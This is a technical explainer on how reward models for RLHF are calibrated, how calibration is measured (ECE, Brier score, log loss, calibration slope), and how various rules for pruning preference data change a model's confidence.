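# How pruning preference data changes the calibration of reward models

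## Reward models, preference labels and what calibration means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The difference between two answers' scores translates into a probability, say 80%, that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. A reward model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often people actually prefer the first answer.

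Developers seldom train reward models on every comparison they could. Some delete comparisons that look easy or on which all annotators agreed, and others decide in advance which comparisons are worth paying for. Either practice changes the mix of votes from which the model learns its probabilities, which can make it overconfident or underconfident. No published study appears to have measured calibration after deleting unanimous comparisons from the training data but keeping them in the test set. Current knowledge of the effect comes from the mathematics of training and from experiments on related questions.

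### From two scores to a probability

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,000 answer pairs, each labelled by four annotators. One of its prompts asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on the recipient's taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as an example of annotators disagreeing about length. Suppose a reward model scores the long answer 3 and the short one 2. The difference between the scores, here 1, is called the margin.

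The usual way to turn a margin into a probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. For answers A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 means 50%, a margin of 1 means 73%, a margin of 2 means 88% and a margin of 4 means 98%. The probability that the model gives to the higher-scoring answer is its confidence.

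Training uses the same formula. For each comparison the developer knows which answer won ($y_w$) and which lost ($y_l$), and adjusts the network to reduce the average of

$$-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l)).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Suppose that 75% of people prefer A. The average loss over their votes is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. The minority's votes limit the margin, because increasing it further would add more loss on those votes than it removed on the majority's. If everyone prefers A, there are no opposing votes, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.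 In practice the margin stays finite because training stops and because the same network has to score every other pair too.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to the scores of both necklace answers does not change the result. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt gives an equivalent reward model.

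If a developer doubles every score, each pair keeps its order, so accuracy (the share of pairs that the model ranks as the annotators did) stays the same. But the model becomes more confident in its rankings: 73% confidence becomes 88%, and 88% becomes 98%. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure the scale of the scores, which determines how confident the model is.

### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

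*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as the alignment of predicted probabilities with true outcome frequencies. A model is calibrated at 88% confidence if, across all the test pairs where its confidence is about 88%, the answer it favoured won 88% of the time. If that answer won only 73% of the time, the model is overconfident, and its margins there are twice as large as they should be. If it won 95% of the time, the model is underconfident and its margins are too small. The expected calibration error summarises these gaps across all confidence levels in one number.

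A reward model's calibration depends on the pairs used to test it, so pruning the test set can change the calibration even when the model's scores stay the same. Suppose a model favours one answer in every test pair with 75% confidence. People choose that answer unanimously in half the pairs and split evenly in the other half, so it wins 75% of the votes overall and the model is perfectly calibrated. Removing the unanimous pairs lowers that share to 50%, which makes the model overconfident by 25 points. Keeping only the unanimous pairs raises it to 100%, which makes the model underconfident by 25 points.

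### What the label stands for

So far "the true probability" has meant the share of people who prefer A, and the Bradley-Terry model can be read this way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out the assumptions. Each answer has a fixed underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. The formula then gives the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the true preference in the same way but without the Bradley-Terry assumption.

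A training set, though, holds labels, and developers make labels from votes in several ways. They may collect a single vote per pair. They may collect several votes and keep only the majority label, the answer most annotators chose. Or they may keep per-vote labels, where each annotator's judgement is a training example of its own. Take again a pair on which 75% of the population prefers A, with annotators drawn independently:

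| Label in the training set | Chance that the label is A | Matching margin |
|---|---|---|
| Single vote | 75% | 1.10 |
| Per-vote labels | 75% | 1.10 |
| Majority of three votes | 84% | 1.69 |
| Majority of five votes | 90% | 2.16 |
| Majority of the whole population | 100% | no finite value |

A reward model trained on five-vote majorities that gives response A a 90% chance of being preferred is calibrated if the test labels are also five-vote majorities. If the test labels are individual votes, 75% of which favor A, the same model is overconfident by 15 points. Training on a single vote per pair and training on every vote separately both teach the model to predict individual votes, but with a single vote the developer can't tell whether annotators would split on a pair or agree.

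The difference shows up in trained models. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, once on majority labels and once on every vote. On held-out MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, average confidence was 79% with majority labels and 67% with per-vote labels. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, which has three to five annotators per pair, the gap was smaller, at 75% and 72% respectively.

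Li and colleagues compared two ways of distributing 50,000 votes, with either one vote on each of 50,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs. They used language models that state a preference probability in words. For one of these models, Gemma-2-9B, the best version trained on single votes predicted the ten-vote averages in a test set more accurately than the best version trained on averages (mean squared error 0.076 against 0.097). The two conditions also used different training methods, and the votes came from another language model playing assorted personas, so the result is weak evidence about human annotators.

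Developers must also decide how to treat ties, where an annotator finds the two answers equally good. A tie differs from half the annotators strongly preferring A and half strongly preferring B, but a plain Bradley-Terry model gives 50% in both cases. Some extensions have a third outcome for ties. If 45 of 100 annotators choose A, 15 choose B and 40 call it a tie, discarding the ties gives a true probability of 75% for A, while counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 65%.

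Calibration also depends on whose preferences the labels record. When a language model supplies the labels, they may not match the preferences of the human population the developer has in mind. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) treats this problem formally. A reward model that matches such labels perfectly can still be miscalibrated for that population.

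### The Anthropic result of 2022

Early evidence on real reward models was encouraging. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described how the AI company Anthropic trained what it called preference models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's language models and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. This produced about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. To test calibration, the researchers held back 35% of the data and plotted accuracy against the score gap, with the Bradley-Terry curve on the same plot. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident.

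This result came from filtered data. The crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons where the preference was stronger than the weakest setting, which also excluded ties. The test set came from the same filtered pool, so the result shows that the scores predicted clear preferences well. A test that included the hesitant choices might have come out differently. The researchers limited their claim to data like the training data. On comparisons written by hand to test honesty, their model was confidently wrong in a few cases, scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance.

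Two years later, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) still noted that very few works had looked at calibration in reward models. More recently, Thies and colleagues examined models from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark in which a reward model picks the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so calibration has to be measured directly rather than inferred from leaderboard rank.

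### Who relies on the probabilities

Anthropic cared about calibration because it planned to use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. In that training, the reward for each answer is its score minus a penalty for drifting from the chatbot's starting point. Full optimisation multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring of two answers by e^(m/w), where m is the margin between their scores and w is the penalty's weight. If the weight is 0.5, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7. Doubling all the scores raises that factor to about 55, as would halving the weight. Errors that look minor in the reward model can therefore become large ones in the chatbot, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns.

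The size of a reward model's scores matters for reinforcement learning, but not for a system that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Sun and colleagues argue more generally that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since any transformation that keeps the order still identifies the best answer. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model barely separates the answers a chatbot is likely to give, even if the ranking is perfect. They measure this separation by the variance of the scores, and multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c². Developers commonly normalise scores before reinforcement learning, which would cancel a uniform doubling but not a distortion that shrinks some margins and leaves others alone.

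Other systems use a reward model's confidence to decide which pairs need a second judgment. A large language model that reasons before it judges takes much more compute than a reward model, so a developer may send it only the pairs with low confidence. Xu and colleagues tried this on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as the second judge. Sending it the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave 89.1%, and sending every pair gave 92.3%.

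Their router measured how far a pair lay from the training data rather than using the margin, because a small margin may just mean that people disagree, which no judge can resolve. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, reports that others do use the margin itself as the measure of uncertainty. Miscalibration directly affects which pairs a router of that type forwards. Suppose it forwards every pair below 75% confidence. If the scores are twice as large as they should be, pairs whose proper confidence lies between 63% and 75% never reach the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends a separate calibration step before using reward scores for routing.

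### Why developers remove comparisons

Pruning means deleting comparisons from a dataset that already has labels. In active learning, the developer selects the comparisons expected to be most informative before labelling and has only those labelled. The main argument for active learning is that it saves money, since careful human judgements are expensive. Pruning doesn't save that money because the labels have already been paid for, but it shortens training and can remove examples that seem to repeat what the model has already learned.

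The training loss explains why easy pairs look redundant. Each vote pushes the two scores apart with a force equal to 1 minus the probability that the model already gives to the chosen answer. This force falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, where another vote for the favourite has about a twenty-eighth of the effect. A vote against the favourite at that margin pushes the other way with a force of 0.982, 55 times as strong, so the model settles at a margin of 4 when there are 55 agreeing votes for each dissent. Each agreeing vote looks expendable, but together they keep the margin at 4, and a filter that deletes them while keeping the dissents lowers it.

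## How to measure a reward model's calibration

A developer measures a reward model's calibration by comparing its probabilities with people's choices on pairs it did not train on. One tempting shortcut in the calculation makes the result meaningless. The usual summary metric, expected calibration error (ECE), can also be zero for a useless model.

### The procedure

Before training, the developer sets aside test pairs drawn at random from the unpruned collection, because a pruned test set distorts the measured calibration. All comparisons that share a prompt should go to the same side of the split. Otherwise the test includes prompts the model was trained on.

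The developer lists each test pair twice, once in each order, and labels an entry 1 if annotators preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* proposed this format for reward models, and *RewardUQ* also uses it. For each entry, the developer applies the logistic function to the first answer's score minus the second's to get the predicted probability that annotators preferred the first answer. If the model gives answer A an 80% chance of being preferred to answer B in one entry, it gives B a 20% chance in the other.

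Next the developer sorts the entries into bins by predicted probability. Ten bins of equal width are common, and *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), an early work to compute ECE for reward models, used ten. For each bin the developer computes the average prediction and the share of entries in which the first answer won, then plots the share against the prediction. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Because every pair appears in both orders, the left half of the diagram is the right half rotated 180° about the centre. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. An underconfident model's curve is S-shaped and steeper than the diagonal in the middle.

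ECE condenses the diagram into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,|f_m - p_m|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of entries in bin m, $n$ the total, $p_m$ the average prediction in the bin and $f_m$ the observed frequency. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, and the model's confidence takes only three values:

| Pairs | Confidence | Favoured answer won | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
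|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.015 + 0.030 = 0.045, so the model's probabilities are off by 4.5 percentage points on average. The table shows only the entries that list the favoured answer first. Including the reversed entries doesn't change the ECE, because their predictions of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10 and frequencies of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 give the same gaps.

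A hundred pairs are far too few to test calibration. If the true frequency in the middle row were 0.75, chance would typically move the observed frequency of 30 pairs by about 8 points. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance errors don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence levels would have an average ECE of nearly 0.06 on samples of 100 pairs, which is more than the 0.045 in the table. Reducing the typical chance error to one point in a bin around 75% takes about 1,900 pairs in that bin. Entering each pair in both orders does not help, since the second entry repeats the information in the first. For the same reason, a developer who estimates the margin of error by resampling the test set should resample whole pairs.

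### Why the chosen answer's probability won't do

Preference datasets usually store each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. Grouping pairs by the probability the model gives to the chosen answer, then checking how often the model was right in each group, doesn't measure calibration. The model is right exactly when that probability is above 50%, so, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* points out, every pair above 50% counts as correct and every pair below 50% counts as wrong.

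In the example above, the model favoured the winner in 24 of the 40 pairs at 60% confidence. The shortcut puts those 24 in a bin with a prediction of 0.60 and an accuracy of 100%, a gap of 0.40. The other 16 go in a bin with a prediction of 0.40 and an accuracy of zero, also a gap of 0.40. At every level of confidence, the gap is 1 minus the model's confidence, whether the model was right or wrong. The shortcut therefore gives 1 minus the average confidence, here 0.265, whatever the annotators chose.

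The shortcut's figure can even fall when calibration gets worse. If the developer doubles all the scores in the example, the three confidence levels become 69%, 90% and 99%. The model is now badly overconfident, and its true ECE rises from 0.045 to 0.153, but the shortcut's figure falls from 0.265 to 0.157.

An alternative to the two-order test set is to bin each pair by the model's confidence in the answer it favours and count how often that answer won. This gives the same ECE, but the diagram covers only the range from 50% to 100%. The method also needs a rule for pairs with equal scores, where the model favours neither answer. Counting these ties as errors, as many accuracy calculations do, would create a 50-point gap between their predicted win rate of 50% and their recorded win rate of 0%.

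The way software stores its data can also make every label the same. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models for control tasks, the preferred item always comes second and the label is always 1. According to the paper, this is why its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range.

### What ECE misses

A model that gives every answer the same score has an ECE of zero on the two-order test set, because it predicts 50% for every entry and the first answer wins in exactly half of them. Yet its scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. Less extremely, a model could rank the 100 pairs in the example as before but always report 69% confidence. Its ECE would also be zero, because the favoured answer won 69 times, but the developer could no longer see which rankings are doubtful.

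Two other measures penalise such models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer, which is also what reward models minimise in training. Lower is better for both, and neither needs bins. A model gets its best expected score on either measure by predicting the true probability for each pair, so it cannot improve its expected score by predicting the average for every pair.

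The table compares the model from the example with the two uninformative models and with a corrected version that outputs the observed frequencies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The last column shows the calibration slope.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.045 | 0.211 | 0.618 | 0.68 |
| Corrected | 0 | 0.207 | 0.603 | 1 |
| Always 69% for the favoured answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1 |
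| Always 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 | undefined |

The original model has the worst ECE of the four, but it is more useful than either constant model and has a better Brier score and log loss than both. Its log loss is only slightly better than that of the model that always predicts 69%, because overconfidence in the 90% group raises it almost as much as separating clear pairs from doubtful ones lowers it.

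The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. When a model gives 99.9% to the losing answer, that pair adds almost 1, the maximum, to the sum of squared errors, but it adds 6.9 to the sum of log losses, where a single pair's contribution has no upper limit. Log loss is therefore better at exposing a few extreme margins, but a handful of wrong labels can dominate it. Both measures also mix calibration with the ability to rank answers, so a fall in the Brier score alone doesn't show whether the model became better calibrated or better at ranking. Even the corrected model has a Brier score of 0.207, because people's choices on these pairs are uncertain.

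The calibration slope shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE does not because it takes absolute values. To find the slope, the developer fits a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the margins, $P = \sigma(b \times \text{margin})$, where b is the slope. A slope of 1 means the margins have the right scale overall. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a slope above 1 underconfidence. Doubling every score of a calibrated model, for instance, gives a slope of 0.5. In the example the slope is 0.68, so the margins are on average nearly one and a half times as large as they should be. Dividing every margin by one constant, known as temperature scaling, corrects this kind of error.

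A single slope can't describe a distortion that varies with confidence. Multiplying the example's margins by 0.68 lowers the 60% predictions, which were already correct, to 57%, and lowers the 90% predictions to 82%, when the correct value is 80%. A model can even have a slope of 1 because overconfidence in one range offsets underconfidence in another. The reliability diagram shows where the errors are, so a developer needs it alongside the slope.

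Errors can also cancel within a bin. Thies and colleagues give an example from weather forecasting. A forecast gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, and it rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other. If the two kinds are equally common, the forecast looks calibrated. The same can happen with a reward model. Suppose it gives its favoured answer a 75% chance of winning on both coding questions and requests for advice, but that answer wins 90% of the time on coding questions and 60% on requests for advice. With equal numbers of each, the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.188, whereas a model that predicted 90% for coding questions and 60% for requests for advice would score 0.165. Calculating ECE separately for each group reveals the problem if the developer knows which groups to check.

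A reward model's ECE can fall even when its training labels get worse, so a drop in ECE needs further checking. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* trained reward models on public preference datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, swapping 30% of the labels cut the ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. The model kept about 94% of its accuracy on UltraFeedback's evaluation set.

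The mathematics of training explains much of this. If everyone prefers A but 30% of the labels are wrong, A wins only 70% of the training comparisons, and the training loss on such a pair is lowest at a margin of 0.85. If all the labels were correct, a larger margin would always lower the loss. The researchers found that predictions moved towards 50% as the noise increased. The noise probably corrected some overconfidence, since the original ECE was high. But if half the labels were swapped, they would carry no information about which response people prefer, and a model that predicted 50% everywhere would still have an ECE of zero. Any change to the training data that shrinks margins can improve the ECE in the same way, so the developer should report accuracy and the Brier score alongside the ECE.

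### Which votes to test against

When several annotators judged each test pair, the developer has to choose whether the outcome is the majority label, the vote of one randomly drawn annotator, or the vote fraction (the share of annotators who chose the first answer). In the earlier example, 75% of people prefer an answer but it wins 90% of five-vote majorities, so a model that correctly predicts 75% looks underconfident by 15 points when measured against majority labels.

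When annotators prefer one response in a pair 75% of the time, a single randomly chosen vote and the fraction of all votes both average 75%, but the fraction is less noisy. In a bin of 100 such pairs with five annotators each, the observed frequency is typically off by about 4 points using one vote per pair and by about 2 points using all five.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a group of reward functions and calls the group calibrated when its combined prediction matches the proportion of people who prefer each answer. Because only a few annotators judge each pair, the observed fraction of votes differs from the true one, and even a perfectly calibrated group has some measured error. Improving the model can't remove this error, but the error doesn't affect which model scores best. If the true share is p and n annotators vote, the squared error from this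 source averages p(1 − p)/n. For a share of 75%, that is 0.188 with one vote, 0.047 with four and 0.019 with ten. A squared error measured against ten-vote fractions will therefore look far better than a Brier score measured against single votes, even for the same model.

The right target depends on how the probability will be used. The majority label is appropriate for predicting the verdict of a five-person panel. The vote fraction is more informative for measuring how removing unanimous pairs changes a model's confidence, because the majority label is the same whether the annotators split three to two or all agreed. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so that vote has to be the target, but it is still enough to show whether a model is calibrated on average.

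Published ECE figures also differ in what the models predict. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports ECEs of 26.7%, 10.6% and 5.2% on RewardBench for three models with 32 billion parameters. The researchers grouped quality ratings into bad, normal and good, then compared the predictions with labels that people and GPT-4o had verified. These figures therefore measure the calibration of quality ratings and are not directly comparable to a pairwise ECE, which measures the calibration of predicted preferences between two responses.

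Thies and colleagues calculated the probability that each of four answers is the best, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers. They prove that, in general, calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on the best answer, or the reverse. The link between calibration and accuracy varied by type of task, and was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well. A reward model's calibration on one type of question is therefore weak evidence of its calibration on another.

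### Models that report a range of scores

A probability of 50% can mean that people disagree about a pair, or that the model had too little training data to score it reliably. Some reward models report a range for each score, which is meant to distinguish the two cases. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing these ranges and proposes measures for evaluating the ranges.

In the necklace example, the scores are 3 and 2. If the model reports each score as accurate to within 0.4, the ranges are 2.6 to 3.4 and 1.6 to 2.4. The difference between the scores could then be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so the probability that a person prefers the long answer lies between 55% and 86%, with a central estimate of 73%. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the two ranges don't overlap, as here, which is the same as requiring the lower limit of the favoured answer's probability to be above 50%.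 If each score were accurate only to within 0.6, the ranges would overlap, the lower limit would fall to 45%, and the prediction would no longer count as confident.

The confident-true rate is the share of all test pairs on which the model is both confident and right. The confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. To rank models, the framework combines the two:

$$\text{ranking score} = \frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

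where T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the numbers of confident ones among them. If a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 50 of those and 5 of the 20 errors, it scores 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46. The weight of 0.2 is a compromise. With a weight of 0, only the proportions of confident predictions would matter, and an inaccurate model could score as well as an accurate one. With a weight of 1, the score would be the confident-true rate minus the confident-false rate, which depends heavily on accuracy.

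For calibration, the framework adds a metric called the expected bound calibration error. It works like ECE, except that a lower limit adds to the error only when it is above the observed frequency, and an upper limit only when it is below. On a two-order test set, the errors for the lower and upper limits are equal because the lower limit for A over B is 1 minus the upper limit for B over A. A model can bring this error to zero by outputting very wide ranges, just as predicting 50% everywhere brings ECE to zero. But its ranges would then always overlap, so it would have no confident predictions and a ranking score of zero.

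The comparison covers these methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that read the output of one frozen language model and score each answer, with the range taken from their disagreement;
- an ensemble of eight versions of the language model, each with a small set of extra trained weights (LoRA adapters);
- repeated predictions from one model with random parts of its final layer switched off (dropout);
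- a Bayesian linear layer on a frozen language model, which calculates the uncertainty from a formula.

The researchers started from either general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these models on three datasets of roughly 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. They used the LoRA and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute these methods require.

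No method was best in every setting. The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. Calibration differed little between methods. For the general-purpose models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.10 and a bound calibration error below 0.01. Across all settings, ECE was typically below 0.10 and bound calibration error below 0.04. The clearest exception was the ensemble of small networks on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model, where the bound calibration error rose sharply.

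These figures come from models that the researchers selected partly for good calibration. When choosing training settings, they first required an ECE below 0.05 and a bound calibration error below 0.01 on UltraFeedback validation data, and then compared ranking scores. A model trained without that step could be less well calibrated. An ECE just under 0.10 on RewardBench would be about twice the UltraFeedback limit, so good calibration on one dataset did not guarantee it on another.

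The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork model raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate, especially for the two methods that freeze the language model and so depend on what it already represents. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the gains in ranking score shrank as size increased. The researchers attribute this to greater overconfidence, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Yet in their reliability diagrams, the smaller models were slightly overconfident on the few pairs where they predicted probabilities far from 50%. These findings are compatible because the ranking score depends on the width of the score ranges, while the diagrams use only the central estimates, so a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still produce ranges that are too narrow.

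## Which comparisons get removed, and by what rule

The most important difference between pruning rules is whether they use the label. Some rules use only the prompt and the two answers, so they keep or remove all the votes on a pair together. Others also use the label, so they can remove votes for the answer most annotators preferred while keeping votes for the other. Active learning can't use the label because it selects pairs before they are labelled.

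The published rules may differ from those the largest companies use. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that the developers of most frontier language models do not disclose their curated preference pairs.

### Agreement between annotators

A developer with several votes per pair can delete the unanimous pairs and keep the split ones. The share of data this removes depends on the number of annotators per pair. If 90% of people prefer one response, three annotators will be unanimous 73% of the time, five 59% and ten 35%. With few annotators, the rule also deletes many pairs on which people disagree. If 75% of people prefer one response, three annotators will be unanimous 44% of the time.

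Other developers instead remove comparisons on which preferences disagree. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists low annotator agreement among the data problems that earlier work had found harmful. *Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by the conflict between preferences on different aspects of an answer. The related *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, 2026) reports that training on as little as 30% of the data gives consistent gains over training on all of it. But conflict between aspects is a poor substitute for disagreement between people, because everyone may prefer the more accurate of two answers even though it is ruder.

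### Score gaps under a pilot model

Most datasets have one vote per pair, so developers often use a model to estimate which pairs are easy. They score both answers with a pilot model, usually an existing reward model, and treat a large gap as a sign of an easy pair. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, write this gap as

$$M_r = |r(y_w) - r(y_l)|.$$

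The rule uses the absolute value of the gap, so it ignores which answer was labeled as chosen. Earlier studies had found that keeping pairs with large gaps improved chatbots. Huang and colleagues tested this rule by keeping the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps. The labels in their datasets came from another reward model, ArmoRM, rather than from human votes.

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) keep the sign of the gap in *Less is More*. If the pilot scores the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 4, the absolute gap is 3 and the pair looks easy. The signed gap is −3, which shows that the pilot's scores contradict the label by a wide margin. A rule based on signed gaps therefore depends on which answer was labeled as chosen.

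A pilot's scores can be wrong, so in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assume access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores they treat as correct. They call a pair easy when the oracle's scores for the chosen and rejected answers are far apart.

### Implicit reward gaps

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this training. The change in an answer's probability serves as its score, called the implicit reward:

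$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained chatbot writes answer y to prompt x, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the frozen copy, and β is a constant the developer sets. Suppose training triples the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The log ratios then differ by log 6, or 1.79, so with β at 0.1 the implicit reward gap is 0.18. DPO puts this gap into the same logistic loss that reward models use, so it corresponds to a 54% chance that the chosen answer wins.

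Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. They compute the gaps using an existing Llama 3 chatbot and the version of it from before preference training, then train other models on the selected pairs. They make the usual argument that models learn little from pairs with large gaps.

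That argument assumes gaps are zero or positive. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable because a negative gap suggests that the label is reversed. But they rank pairs by the signed gap, so the most negative gaps come first. If the selecting model disagreed with the labels on 25% of pairs, the smallest tenth would all be disagreements, with no close calls.

Gao and colleagues use nearly the same measure but keep pairs from the opposite end of the ranking. They split the dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half and compute its loss on the other half. They repeat this for three random splits and define each pair's difficulty as the average of its three losses, all from models that did not train on it. For any one model, the loss rises as the signed gap falls, so ranking pairs from low to high loss also ranks them from large to small gap. Gao and colleagues keep the easiest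 50% of pairs in one dataset and 60% in another.

Some rules combine both kinds of gap. Huang and colleagues subtract the absolute implicit gap from the absolute score gap and keep the pairs with the largest difference, which are those that the reward model separates clearly and the chatbot doesn't yet. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the chatbot favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps would give 11.7 and mark the pair as very valuable, but subtracting the absolute gaps gives 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3.

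Deng and colleagues convert each signed gap into a probability that the label is right, then combine the probabilities as if the sources were independent. Two sources at 70% give a combined probability of 84%, while one at 90% and one at 20% give 69%. They keep the 10% of pairs with the highest combined probability, which favours pairs where both sources agree with the label.

### Verdicts from other models

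R3 is a reward model that writes an explanation before its verdict. To train it, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) began with 20,000 public examples that included comparisons, single answers to grade and true-or-false judgements. They had DeepSeek-R1 judge every example and discarded those where its verdict differed from the label, which left about 14,000. They then ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, five times on each remaining example without step-by-step reasoning, and removed every example it got right all five times. This left about 4,000.

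If Qwen3-4B has a 90% chance of matching the label in each independent run, the rule removes the example 59% of the time, compared with 3% if the chance is 50%. An example always stays if Qwen3-4B gives the same wrong verdict five times. The final dataset therefore contains examples where DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the label but Qwen3-4B did not reliably agree.

Removing the easy examples appears to have reduced accuracy only slightly. With the same lightweight training method, a 14-billion-parameter R3 model scored 90.2% on RewardBench after training on 14,000 examples and 89.3% after training on 4,000.

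Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mainly removed pairs whose labels conflicted with other models' judgements. They began with 40 million pairs and first built a smaller collection with the help of human annotators. In each of eight rounds, they tested a reward model on human-verified pairs and added new pairs similar to those that were difficult for it. They retrieved up to eight new pairs for each one the model got wrong, four if it assigned the right answer a probability of 60%, and one if that probability was 95%.

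Automatic checks then filtered the remaining data. One kept any pair where the best reward model gave the labelled winner more than a 50% chance of being preferred, and sent the others to language models for a new judgement. Another kept pairs whose label matched a reward model trained only on human-verified data and also matched either the language models or the best reward model. The curated dataset had 26 million pairs, 65% of the original number.

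The table compares the rules. "Answers only" means that swapping the label would not change whether the rule keeps the pair.

| Rule | What it removes | Share kept | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Pairs on which all annotators agree | Depends on panel size | Votes |
| Absolute score gap, tested by Huang and colleagues | Small gaps | 40% | Answers only |
| Absolute score gap minus absolute implicit gap, Huang and colleagues | Small differences between the two gaps | 40% | Answers only |
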